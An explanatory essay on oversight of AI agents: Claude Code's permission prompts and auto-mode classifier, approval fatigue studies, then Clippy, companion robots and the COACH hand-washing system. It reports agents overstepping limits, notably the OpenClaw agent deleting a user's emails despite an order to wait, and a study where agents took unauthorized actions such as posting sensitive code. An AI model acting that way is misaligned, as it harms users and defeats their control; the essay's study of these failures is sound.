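On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, extending it to people who don't program. Mistakes in their work may be harder to reverse, since a sent email can't be taken back as reliably as a programmer can restore an earlier version of a file. The evidence Anthropic published with the change covers only Claude Code.

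### What an approval rate measures

Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many click without reading. The figure alone is weak evidence of this, because if 97 percent of the proposed actions are harmless and useful, a programmer who reads every prompt carefully will also approve 97 percent of them.

Many users avoided the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule approving some commands in advance, and nearly all of them had a rule broad enough to allow practically any command. About 62 percent had used the mode that skips prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. So for many users, the fair comparison is between auto mode and no review at all.

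*Let the Agent Do It?* draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, of whom 107 answered questions about prompts. Of these, 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent said they skimmed them, and 21 percent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which cancelled out the speed the agent was supposed to provide. Others approved requests because they had to deliver something that afternoon. Hurried approvals are a poor record of what people want, so a system that learned permissions from them would learn the wrong ones.

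Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work, and users reject 39 percent of these plans. This suggests that the same users who approve commands with little scrutiny will use their judgement when they can understand what they are approving. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* offers a reason.

According to that 2026 paper, the typical prompt shows a raw command on a single line, while plans and edit previews give the user the most information.

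*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) explains that a command can reveal little about what it will do. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. The paper analysed 290 reports about agents' handling of files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompts gave them too little information.

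Rejecting a plan also differs from rejecting a command. It often means "do it another way", and there is nearly always another way to write a program. A better comparison would put a dangerous step into a plan and count how many people noticed it, but Anthropic reports no such test.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic did run that kind of test on single commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm to work with Claude Code in a specially prepared environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. The classifier judged the same commands. The table combines Anthropic's reported results.

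| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused 13.6 percent of the commands, while the classifier blocked 89 percent. Human review would have added very little to the automated check, because the testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed.

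About 17 percent of testers refused a dangerous command when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. This is the most direct measurement of approval fatigue in the evidence on Claude Code. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, and those who reached a fiftieth prompt may have included more people who click through prompts quickly.

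Fatigue can't explain why about five in six testers approved a dangerous command near the start. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a mathematical model of a tiring reviewer to show that asking about more actions can make an agent less safe, because each question about a harmless action uses up the reviewer's attention. Asking less often should help, but on the testers' figures it would only bring refusals back to their early rate of about 17 percent. Yan's results are consistent with this. People who wrote rules answered about 11 prompts on average instead of 18, yet approved a larger share of the unrequested actions they saw.

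The testers were not risking projects of their own, and they may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in the test environment could do harm. A programmer whose customer database is at stake would probably read the prompts more carefully, at least in her first week. But she would eventually have seen months of harmless prompts, which the testers had not.

The classifier's 89 percent means little without its rate of false alarms, because it could block every dangerous command by blocking everything. In tests reported in March, it wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic's employees and missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. A request to "clean up" a proposed code change, for example, doesn't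 authorise overwriting the project's shared history. This is again the problem of specific consent, and Anthropic had found no fix whose benefits outweighed its side effects. The company acknowledged that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting data from a live database, appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

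Users chose their own mode at that time, so the two groups of sessions may have involved different work. Anthropic's documentation recommends manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code, and users who agree would do their riskiest tasks in manual mode. The same problem applies to the company's finding that teams that adopted auto mode submit about 25 percent more code changes.

The percentages also describe only flagged sessions. If, for example, the safety systems flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions but three in 1,000 auto mode sessions, about 6 in 100,000 manual sessions and 7 in 100,000 auto mode sessions would contain serious unrequested harm, and auto mode's advantage would disappear. Anthropic doesn't report the actual flagging rates or how often human reviewers agreed with the model's grades.

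All these figures come from the company that sells the product. The tester study is still hard to dismiss, because a gap between 14 and 89 percent would remain even if the figures were off by a good deal. The comparison of real sessions is much weaker evidence.

Outside assessments are fewer. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, accepted that constant approvals don't produce safe behaviour, but in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) he noted that auto mode let through 11 percent of dangerous commands. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. Yan cites a stress test of auto mode in which Ji and colleagues found that automated permission systems missed some cases where the agent overstepped when the user's request was deliberately ambiguous.

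### Whether users lose agency

A classifier that looks for danger won't stop an agent from doing something harmless that its user doesn't want. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* gave an agent full permission and found that it had created extra files and rewritten the project's introductory page. Another asked for changes to one project and found changes in others. With manual approval, they could have refused each edit. Auto mode allows edits within the project folder without sending them to the classifier, so the user finds them afterwards or not at all.

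Some people also use prompts to keep track of what the agent is doing. One interviewee understood the individual requests but lost track of the agent's work once the prompts were off. In the survey, 22 percent refused blanket permission and preferred to be asked each time. These people can switch back, but a default mostly affects those who never open the settings. Vonk (2026), a satisfied user who had chosen auto mode himself in June, wrote in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* that a default "also applies to everyone who never thought about it".

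The counterargument is that these prompts gave users little agency to begin with, because users approve 97 percent of them and reviewers approve even dangerous commands most of the time. Users would lose little by giving up such prompts, and could turn their attention to decisions that shape the work, such as what the agent may touch, whether its plan makes sense and when to stop it. Many practitioners already do this. In the survey, 69 percent said they interrupt or redirect an agent while it works, and 51 percent said they set limits beforehand. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes a similar pattern in Anthropic's usage data, where experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often.

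For most users this second argument is the better one, but auto mode, the new default, removes the prompts without adding a plan to review. Planning is a separate mode that the user has to choose, and Vonk stopped using it when he moved to auto mode. A plan also can't cover every decision the agent makes along the way. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites a study by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming once at the end, when an early mistake may already have spoiled everything after it.

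Limits set in advance have a different weakness, because people don't always keep to them. Before the simulated day began, Yan asked participants how an assistant should handle particular actions. In 56 cases, someone in the rules group answered "never" and later received a prompt about the same unrequested action. They approved it in 24 of those cases. A firm rule would have enforced the earlier answer. That would have protected their agency if they had stopped paying attention, but not if they had changed their minds, and a click on "allow" doesn't show which had happened.

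Even a refusal can be unclear. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued the task another way, and he or she couldn't tell whether this respected the refusal. Someone who refuses to let an agent open a password file may mean only that file, or that the agent shouldn't use her passwords at all. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends letting users say which they mean. The same ambiguity arises when auto mode blocks an action and Claude Code looks for an alternative, but the user may not know there was anything to clarify.

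### The OpenClaw inbox

An instruction to wait is the simplest limit a user can set. In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, gave that instruction to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. TechBriefly (2026) reports that she asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had handled a small test inbox well for weeks, but when she connected it to her much larger main inbox, it started deleting emails. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

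TechBriefly reports that more than 200 emails were lost, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them.

Yue thought the size of the inbox had caused the failure. A language model can handle only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long session the agent condenses what came before, which is called context compaction. Her instruction was apparently lost in the condensed version. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had already removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find. Afterwards the agent apologised and promised it wouldn't happen again, as IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports. Like her instruction, the promise was only text in a conversation, so it offered no more protection.

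Yue wanted to be asked and the agent didn't ask, so approval fatigue played no part here. Her case supports permission prompts like those in Claude Code's manual mode, where the program waits for an answer and the model doesn't have to remember to wait. It is also evidence against relying on interruption alone, because a user can interrupt an agent only if the stop command works from wherever she is. Like a long run of harmless prompts, the weeks with the test inbox may have given her a reason to relax, but they couldn't show how the agent would behave with far more email.

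### How often agents exceed their authority

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents do things their users haven't authorised. They collected 44 documented cases and developed them into 286 simulated tasks. In one, a user lets an agent consult a programming forum about an error, and the agent uses her account to post a reply containing sensitive code. Four models attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs.

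The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 percent of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5 to 26.6 percent across combinations of model, reasoning effort and harness. Overall, it was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3 percent) as at high effort (19.1 percent).

The researchers built the tasks around situations in which agents had already overstepped, and they left the forbidden actions technically possible, so the result doesn't mean that an agent oversteps in one of every five ordinary tasks. But they counted only the oversteps they had specified beforehand, so they may have missed others.

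More than a third of the oversteps occurred in tasks where the unauthorised action caused no direct harm to safety or privacy. In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 20.8 percent of runs when the action was harmless and 17.9 percent when it was harmful, a difference that was not significant. A check for destructive actions isn't designed to catch harmless oversteps, and Anthropic's comparison of serious harm in real sessions leaves them out. The user may still mind them, as people minded the unapproved study session in the calendar experiment.

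Agents that consulted the user before finishing a task overstepped in 14.0 percent of runs, compared with 21.6 percent for the rest. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task. But asking may not have caused the difference, because models that are more careful in general may both ask more and overstep less.

The simulated user in these runs also never got tired, and it refused the unauthorised actions that agents proposed. Real users would probably approve many of these actions, as Yan's participants did. Asking users more often would therefore turn oversteps into authorised actions, including some that users approved without reading the prompt.

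## Microsoft's Office Assistant: help from a visible character

Microsoft's Office Assistant, which came with Office 97, gave help through an animated character. The default was a paperclip called Clippit, better known as Clippy. It offered advice nobody had requested, and many people hated it. The researchers whose work it was based on had designed a more careful way of deciding when to interrupt, but Microsoft left that out.

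### Lumiere: working out that someone is stuck

Microsoft Research began the Lumiere project in 1993, several years before LookOut. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes early studies in which people worked on tasks in the spreadsheet program Excel while experts in another room watched their screens and typed advice. The participants thought the advice came from an experimental help system. The experts could often work out what someone was trying to do, but they were rarely certain. Bad advice caused problems because participants took it seriously and started trying out the features it mentioned. To the experts, this looked like confirmation that they had guessed correctly, so they sent more of the same advice. With practice, the experts offered help less readily and phrased it conditionally ("if you are trying to do x, then...").

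Lumiere's Excel prototype looked for the kinds of clues that had helped the experts, such as a search through several menus, a pause after a burst of activity, or an undo. It combined them in a Bayesian network, which models how likely each clue is in different circumstances, to infer their probable cause. For instance, people are more likely to pause when they would welcome help, but they may also pause because they were distracted.

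Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user wants help 10 percent of the time, and that she pauses in 60 percent of those moments and 20 percent of the others. After a pause, the probability that she wants help is

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.25

If she also searches several menus, which is five times as likely when she wants help as when she doesn't, the probability rises to 0.625. This assumes the two clues are independent once we know whether she wants help. Lumiere gave older clues less weight because a menu search from ten minutes ago is weak evidence of what she needs now.

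When the probability that the user needed help passed a threshold the user had set, a small window appeared with advice. Horvitz's own account, *Lumiere Project*, describes a "volume control" in that window, a slider from "bother me less" to "bother me more". The window didn't move the cursor, so the user could keep typing. If the user ignored it, it disappeared with a short apology, and the advice didn't return until the model's estimate of the user's most likely needs had changed.

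### What Microsoft shipped

The product covered far more ground than the prototype but knew much less about the person using it.

| | Lumiere's Excel prototype | Office Assistant in Office 97 |
|---|---|---|
| Range | About 40 problems | Up to thousands of goals in each program |
| The user's skill | Kept in a profile between sessions | Ignored |
| Recent actions | Combinations over time | A few simple actions, the latest only |
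| Typed questions | Interpreted together with recent actions | Interpreted separately |
| Uninvited help | When the probability passed the user's threshold | When a simple rule applied |
| Appearance | A small window that timed out | An animated character |

The probabilistic model ran only when the user asked for help. Horvitz writes that the Office team added a fairly simple set of rules for uninvited tips. These rules did not estimate whether the user wanted to be interrupted, and Horvitz says his group worried that they would distract people.

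The most notorious rule concerned letters. Steven Sinofsky, who worked on Office at the time, describes it in Hardcore Software's *042. Clippy, The F\*cking Clown* (the title uses Bill Gates's name for the character). If a user opened a new document, typed "Dear" and a name, and pressed return, the Assistant appeared and said they seemed to be writing a letter. Accepting its help opened a complicated series of options, most of which went unused. Sinofsky calls this rule "the mistake". The team had thought the rule harmless because Word already announced the letter feature in a yellow bar across the top of the screen.

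The rule probably detected letters quite well, but it couldn't detect whether the writer wanted help, and most people who type "Dear" know how to write the rest of the letter. PINATA's count of pointing errors also can't show whether the user wants help.

Sinofsky and the Microsoft researcher behind the Bayesian work still disagree about why the assistant failed. According to Sinofsky, the researcher later told *The Economist* that Office hadn't used enough of that work. Sinofsky thinks the technology was inadequate at the time, because Office had too many commands for software to guess which one a person needed. Neither view has had a proper test, because the thresholds and the volume control never reached customers. The prototype covered 40 problems, which is little evidence that it would have coped with thousands.

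### What users objected to

Luke Swartz's 2003 undergraduate thesis at Stanford, *Why People Hate the Paperclip*, found that people's responses to the Assistant depended on what they took the character to be, how it looked, and whether it followed ordinary social etiquette. Swartz interviewed Word users and ran an experiment with different characters, according to The Harvard Crimson's *What Not to Do With a Paper Clip*. He concluded that both the idea and its execution were at fault. Clippy didn't leave people feeling in control, it broke etiquette, and its worst feature was the offer to help with letters. One Harvard student told the newspaper that he had "learned how to write letters in grade two". Some of the people Swartz studied did find Clippy helpful, and even entertaining.

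*About why people hate Clippy* (Nova, 2009) quotes Swartz's finding that beginners, the Office Assistant's intended users, were unsure of its purpose. More experienced users thought the Assistant was responsible for things Word did by itself, such as automatic formatting. Switching off the paperclip would not have stopped Word from reformatting their lists.

Microsoft had tested the character intensively in several countries from 1994, and Sinofsky remembers more praise than most people would now believe. Torres (2017) quotes Swartz's explanation in *Clippy, the underappreciated icon we never knew we'd miss*: "if one merely tests an interface once, annoyances may not present themselves."

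Microsoft (2001) turned the Assistant off by default in Office XP, saying the software was so easy to use that nobody needed it. Microsoft removed it altogether in Office 2007 (Tom's Hardware).

### Whether interrupting was the problem

Clippy's reputation suggested that people can't stand uninvited help from a character. *Be Quiet?* (Xiao, Catrambone and Stasko, 2003) tested this by giving 49 students a text editor that worked only through unfamiliar key combinations. One group had a printed manual, a second could ask questions aloud to a talking face on the screen, and a third could do the same but also got unprompted suggestions from the face. A hidden researcher decided what the face said, following strict rules. The face could suggest a quicker command when a student was working inefficiently, or name the command the student would obviously need next, such as paste after copy. It could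 suggest each command only once, and never one the student had already used or asked about.

The three groups finished in similar times and remembered about the same number of commands. But 12 of the 15 students who received uninvited suggestions liked them, while four of the 18 whose assistant only answered questions liked the idea of suggestions. The group that received suggestions strongly agreed that they had come at the right moment. All the students who worked with the face knew Clippy, and their opinions of it were decidedly negative, with one saying, "It's like a stalker."

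The students seem to have objected to Clippy's bad suggestions and then extended that objection to suggestions they hadn't yet received. This is a reason for caution about surveys that ask people to imagine proactive help. But the experiment favored the assistant, because a person chose what it said, the next step was easy to predict, and nobody heard the same tip twice. *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Agent Competence on User Performance* (2004) later tested less competent assistants and found that the kinds of errors an assistant made affected how useful people thought it was. Participants performed better when they could choose between the assistant and a help screen.

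### Being polite to a computer

Microsoft's choice of a character drew on the work of Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves, Stanford researchers who advised the Office team. They argued that people automatically apply social rules to computers, even though they know computers aren't people. On this view, people treat a computer as a social actor, a participant with a role and intentions. Nass, Steuer and Tauber set out the theory in 1994 under the name "computers are social actors", and Reeves and Nass extended it to other media in their 1996 book *The Media Equation*.

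One of the founding experiments relied on a familiar kind of politeness. People who are asked "How did I do?" tend to answer more kindly than they would if someone else asked about the same performance. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, describes the procedure in detail:

1. A computer showed each participant 20 facts about American culture, and the participant rated how much she already knew about each. She believed that the computer was choosing facts to suit her, but everyone saw the same ones.
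2. She took a 12-question multiple-choice test.
3. The computer told her that she had answered eight questions correctly, whatever she had chosen, and praised its own teaching.
4. She rated the tutoring and scoring against 21 adjectives, such as "friendly" and "competent". Half of the participants did this on the computer that had taught them, and half on an identical one in the next room.

In a 1994 experiment, people rated a computer more favorably when they gave their ratings on that computer than when they gave them elsewhere, as if to spare its feelings. The computer had no face or voice and never called itself "I". Heyselaar repeated the experiment in 2022, following the original script, and found no difference.

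| | Participants | Rating on the same computer | Rating on another computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 20 | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| 2022 | 132 | 5.7 | 5.7 |

Heyselaar's explanation is that a computer praising itself was new and strange in the early 1990s but no longer is. This contradicts the original theory, which held that experience with computers would make no difference. In support, she cites studies that found no effect with a text chatbot in 2003 and with robots in 2021. She also suggests that people may now assume all computers are connected, and so may have been polite in both rooms. That would explain why both groups in 2022 gave ratings as high as those of the polite group in 1994. The original study had ten people in each group, so it may also have overstated the effect.

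Recent papers mostly keep the theory but narrow it. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) treats its core as still valid, except possibly for desktop computers. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) predicts that it will hold for chatbots, partly because they are still new and partly because they give stronger social cues. The first reason will weaken as people get used to chatbots. The second is better, because the 1994 experiment deliberately removed almost every cue, so its failure is weak evidence about a machine that talks. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) examines which features, such as a name or an avatar, make a computer a social actor again. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) gives the theory some new support, since people's immediate feelings of agency when they told a computer to do something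 fitted its predictions.

### Rudeness, judgement and refusal

If people apply social rules to a character, they read more into its uninvited suggestion than the words themselves. Someone who leans over a colleague's desk to explain how to write a letter implies that she can't. If he does it again after she has said no, he is ignoring her. A larger click area around a link may be just as unnecessary, but it implies nothing about her, and if it annoys her, she will probably see it as a software fault.

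Being watched can have a similar effect. In *The Effects of Animated Characters on Anxiety*, Rickenberg and Reeves (2000) had people use two shopping websites with no character, a character that ignored them, or a character that closely followed their work. According to Xiao and colleagues' summary, people with the watchful character were more anxious and made more mistakes than people with the character that ignored them, though this depended on personality. Software that silently adjusts an interface also has to monitor its user, perhaps more thoroughly, but no visible character reminds her that she is being monitored.

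None of these experiments directly compared a character's suggestion with a silent change, so the contrast between them is an inference. It also has an exception, because the users who blamed Clippy for automatic formatting treated a silent change as something the character had done to them. If a designer puts a character on the screen, users may therefore see silent changes as social acts too.

The argument for a visible assistant is that a user knows it is there and can ask what it is doing, tell it to stop, or switch it off. The phone classifier that answers permission requests for its owner offends nobody, but she can't refuse a decision she never hears about. Hidden decisions threaten agency more than insults do because they can take away a user's choices.

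But a designer can get these benefits without a character. Word's yellow bar was visible and could be ignored, and Lumiere's plain window gave users more control than the paperclip did. A character adds conversation, which is valuable when someone finds menus difficult or wants company. Studies of home agents have found that people's preferences about visibility can change with memory loss.

### Robots that start the conversation

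ElliQ is a tabletop robot made by Intuition Robotics to keep older people company. It starts conversations, for example by asking how its owner slept or suggesting some exercise. New York State's Office for the Aging began giving it to older residents in 2022. The following year the agency reported that they interacted with it more than 30 times a day, and announced a 95 percent reduction in loneliness. But the agency was judging its own programme, and people who agree to live with a talking robot are probably more receptive to one than those who decline. The interaction count also doesn't distinguish the conversations people wanted from the ones they merely answered.

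A smaller study, *Co-STAR* (Akinrintoyo and Salomons, 2026), shows in more detail who uses such a robot and who doesn't. It placed a therapy robot for a week in the homes of nine people with dementia, all able to consent to taking part. The robot led half-hour sessions of cognitive stimulation, in which people talk about famous faces, well-known places or common sayings. It spoke only after the participant unlocked a tablet and pressed a start button.

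They completed 31 sessions, about half of the 63 planned, but the number ranged from none to eight. One man, Gideon, did three on the first day. Counted by days, the nine used the robot on only 26 of 63. The researchers traced the 37 missed days to these causes:

| Reason | Days missed |
|---|---|
| No caregiver available | 10 |
| Technical failure | 8 |
| Loss of interest | 7 |
| Difficulty with the tablet | 6 |
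| Other things to do | 6 |

A robot that spoke first might have helped Esther, who enjoyed the sessions but couldn't manage the swipe that unlocked the tablet. It wouldn't have fixed an unreliable internet connection, and Julia and Martha, who lost interest, might have found its invitations as unwelcome as Clippy's.

Participants who lived with a caregiver averaged 4.3 sessions, and those who lived alone averaged 2.8. Akinrintoyo and Salomons attribute the difference to caregivers, who often started the sessions and worked the tablet. But Gideon, who lived with a caregiver, needed no help, and without him that group's average falls to 3.0. The reason for joining made a bigger difference. The four people who hoped the therapy would benefit them averaged 4.75 sessions, while the four who took part mainly because their families wanted to help averaged 2.25. Julia's partner said, "She wouldn't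 have done it on her own." With nine people, these averages are only suggestive, but they are a reason to ask whose wishes a robot would be following if it invited someone to a session. If a daughter sets the robot to suggest therapy every morning, her father has to refuse her request whenever he doesn't want a session.

A week is also too short to show whether interest lasts. Heyselaar cites a study in which people talked to a chatbot companion for three weeks and liked it less each time.

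### Telling people that they are dealing with a machine

People can mistake a voice on the telephone or a chatbot with a human name for a person, which was not a risk with Clippy. Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI. The information must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. Providers can leave it out when the fact would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person in the circumstances.

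For someone with dementia, both the exception and the timing are a problem. What is obvious to an observant person may not be obvious to her, and she may have forgotten Monday's announcement by Tuesday. Under the Act's preamble, providers should consider people who are vulnerable because of age or disability if the system is also meant for them. A provider could do this by having a companion robot repeat the information, or answer truthfully whenever she asks what it is.

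Telling people that they are dealing with a machine prevents a false belief, but it doesn't remove the social pressure of a request. The students in 1994 knew that they were rating a computer. In the therapy study, the partner of a participant named Benjamin also knew that Misty was a machine, yet she said "Bye-bye, Misty" when the researchers came to collect it after its week in the couple's living room.

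## COACH: prompting people with dementia through hand-washing

COACH (Cognitive Orthosis for Assisting aCtivities in the Home) works without the user having to operate it, unlike the therapy robot that Esther couldn't start by herself. A camera above a sink tracks the user's hands while she washes them, and a recorded voice tells her what to do next if she gets stuck. Alex Mihailidis, Jennifer Boger, Jesse Hoey and colleagues developed it in Toronto during the 2000s for people with moderate to severe dementia, who may not remember how or why to press a button.

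Someone with dementia may forget the next step of a task, so a relative or care worker often has to stand beside her and remind her. Mihailidis, Boger and colleagues report in *The Use of an Intelligent Prompting System for People with Dementia* (2007) that families find this upsetting and embarrassing because it invades her privacy and reverses their roles. The team chose hand-washing because people with dementia find it hard to plan and start, but it is fairly safe.

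### Five things COACH can do

COACH divides the task into five steps: turning on the water, using soap, rinsing, turning off the water and drying. The first two can come in either order. At any moment, COACH does one of the following:

| Action | When she needs to turn on the water |
|---|---|
| Wait | COACH stays silent and keeps tracking her hands |
| Minimal prompt | After her name: "you're washing your hands. Can you turn the water on?" |
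| Specific prompt | After her name: "try turning the silver knobs" |
| Specific prompt with video | The same words, with a film of the step from her own viewpoint |
| Call a caregiver | Someone comes in and helps with that step |

These graduated prompts are meant to give her the least detail that will work, so that she does as much of the thinking as she can. A prompt is at level 4 on the automation scale, because COACH suggests an action and she carries it out. COACH never turns the tap itself, but it calls the caregiver without asking her first.

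### What the planning model has to guess

LookOut handled each email separately, but COACH has to account for how a prompt will affect the rest of the hand-washing. It uses a partially observable Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible situations, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one situation to another, and the rewards and penalties along the way. "Partially observable" means that the software can't determine for certain which situation it is in, so it assigns a probability to each one. A program calculates beforehand which action gives the highest expected total of rewards minus penalties for any set of probabilities.

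The camera shows only where the hands and towel are, so COACH infers from their movements whether the water is running and whether the hands are soapy. It also estimates whether the person is aware of what she is doing, what kind of prompt she responds to, and how severe her dementia is. Her awareness can change during a wash, and her responsiveness can change from day to day, but the model treats the severity of her dementia as fixed over an eight-week trial.

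*Assisting Persons with Dementia during Handwashing* (Hoey, von Bertoldi and colleagues, 2007) describes the rule that connects these estimates to her behaviour. She will do the right thing if she is aware, or if she is unaware but responsive and gets the correct prompt. Otherwise she will do nothing or something else. COACH therefore lowers its estimate of her awareness if her hands stay still for a long time, and its estimate of her responsiveness if she ignores a prompt.

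The model gives a large reward for a finished wash and a penalty for every prompt, because prompts can make people feel less independent. *Automated Handwashing Assistance For Persons With Dementia Using Video* (Hoey, Poupart and colleagues, 2009) describes the version used in the trial. In that version, specific prompts carry a larger penalty than minimal ones, and any prompt carries a larger penalty if the person is already aware. A second prompt in a row adds a further penalty, which partly accounts for the way interruptions add up.

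Boger, Hoey and colleagues set these values by hand in *A Planning System Based on Markov Decision Processes* (2006), adjusting them until the system behaved well in simulated washes. They point out that the penalty for calling a caregiver must be smaller than the reward for a finished wash. Otherwise, the software could get its best score by doing nothing forever and leaving the wash unfinished.

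### When waiting beats prompting

In an earlier version of COACH, described in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Task Assistance for Persons with Dementia* (Boger, Poupart and colleagues, 2005), the reward for finishing was 300 and the penalty for a minimal prompt was 4. The probabilities in this example are invented.

A woman soaps her hands and then stops moving. COACH estimates a 60 percent chance that she knows what to do next. If she does, she has an 80 percent chance of starting to rinse within five seconds. If she doesn't, she won't move without a prompt, and another five seconds of confusion will make her one percentage point less likely to finish. Finishing has a value of 300, so that delay would reduce the expected value by 3.

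Prompting immediately costs 4. If COACH waits, the probability that she starts by herself is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and no prompt is necessary. In the other 0.52 of cases, COACH has to prompt her after all. The expected cost of waiting is

0.52 × 4 + 0.4 × 3 = 3.28

so COACH waits. If she still hasn't moved after five seconds, the probability that she knows what to do falls to 0.12 / 0.52, or about 0.23. The same calculation now gives a different answer:

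| Moment | Probability that she knows what to do | Cost of a prompt now | Expected cost of waiting five seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her hands stop | 0.60 | 4 | 3.28 |
| Five seconds later | 0.23 | 4 | 5.57 |

COACH prompts her at the second moment. Waiting has given it information about her that LookOut might have had to get by asking her a question.

It can also be better to wait after a prompt. In Boger and colleagues' simulations, COACH waited longer before repeating its request to dry her hands to a woman who had been slow to respond than it did for someone likely to respond quickly. A simpler model that didn't estimate responsiveness repeated the prompt to both.

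The elaborate planning may matter less than the general idea. In simulations by Hoey and colleagues, the computed plan averaged 4.8 and hand-written thresholds averaged 4.6, a difference that was not significant.

### Eight weeks at the sink

*The COACH prompting system to assist older adults with dementia through handwashing* (Mihailidis, Boger and colleagues, 2008) reports the results of the main trial, which took place in a long-term care home in Toronto in 2007. The researchers recruited eight people. One left because of unrelated health problems, and they withdrew another because her aggression raised safety concerns. The other six washed their hands once each weekday for eight weeks. A caregiver helped them in her usual way for the first two weeks, COACH helped for the next two, and then the researchers repeated both periods.

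Each day the caregiver took the participant to the sink in a wheelchair and asked her to wash her hands. In the COACH periods, the caregiver then left the room and came back only if COACH called her or she thought the participant needed her. The table shows averages per wash. The scores are from a standard 30-point test of memory and reasoning, on which 10 to 19 indicates moderate dementia and 9 or less indicates severe dementia.

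| Participant | Test score at the start | Steps without caregiver's help, COACH off | Steps without caregiver's help, COACH on | Caregiver interactions, COACH off | Caregiver interactions, COACH on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 81 | 19 | 3.60 | 4.53 | 4.10 | 1.33 |
| Woman, 73 | 12 | 4.95 | 5.00 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Woman, 87 | 12 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Woman, 89 | 11 | 4.57 | 5.00 | 2.05 | 1.94 |
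| Woman, 92 | 10 | 4.10 | 5.00 | 1.95 | 0.00 |
| Woman, 88 | 5 | 0.38 | 1.33 | 15.19 | 15.56 |

For the five people with moderate dementia, the average number of steps completed without a caregiver's help rose from 4.4 to 4.9, and caregiver interactions fell by about 60 percent. But the women aged 73 and 87 hardly needed help to begin with, and the man and the 92-year-old account for more than 90 percent of the fall in interactions. Their results got worse when the researchers took COACH away and improved when it came back, which suggests that the improvement came from COACH and not just from practice.

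COACH did little to help the 88-year-old with severe dementia. She managed about one more step alone, but her caregiver had to intervene just as often. Her condition was getting worse, and in the last two weeks she completed no steps in response to 40 correct prompts. An earlier version had similar trouble with "Mrs. Smith", an 84-year-old with severe Alzheimer's disease, who responded to only 6 percent of its 325 prompts.

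The 89-year-old usually skipped the soap. In one wash that Hoey and colleagues describe, she rinsed her hands and began drying them without using it. COACH gave her a minimal prompt after 31 seconds and a video after 49, then called the caregiver, who pointed at the soap, and she used it. Mihailidis and colleagues seem to count her among four people who became independent with COACH. But she had nearly two caregiver interactions per wash, which is hard to reconcile with independence, so three is a safer count.

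### How much the prompts contributed

COACH gave 147 correct prompts during the trial and 152 unnecessary ones. More than a third of the unnecessary prompts told people to use soap after they had finished washing, often while they were drying their hands. The designers had made COACH's estimate return gradually to "unwashed", in case it had wrongly registered the task as complete. The 87-year-old, who washed her hands well without COACH, would ask what she had done, then tell it to "Shut up". The man followed prompts more readily than anyone else, so wrong ones could send him back to an earlier step and leave him confused.

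Only 30 of the correct prompts led to a completed step, and 25 of those were with the five people who had moderate dementia. Over 20 washes each, these five completed about 46 more steps without a caregiver than their results with COACH off would predict. The prompts they followed can't account for all of this gain. Mrs. Smith's results support this, since COACH helped with only about a third of the steps she completed without a caregiver.

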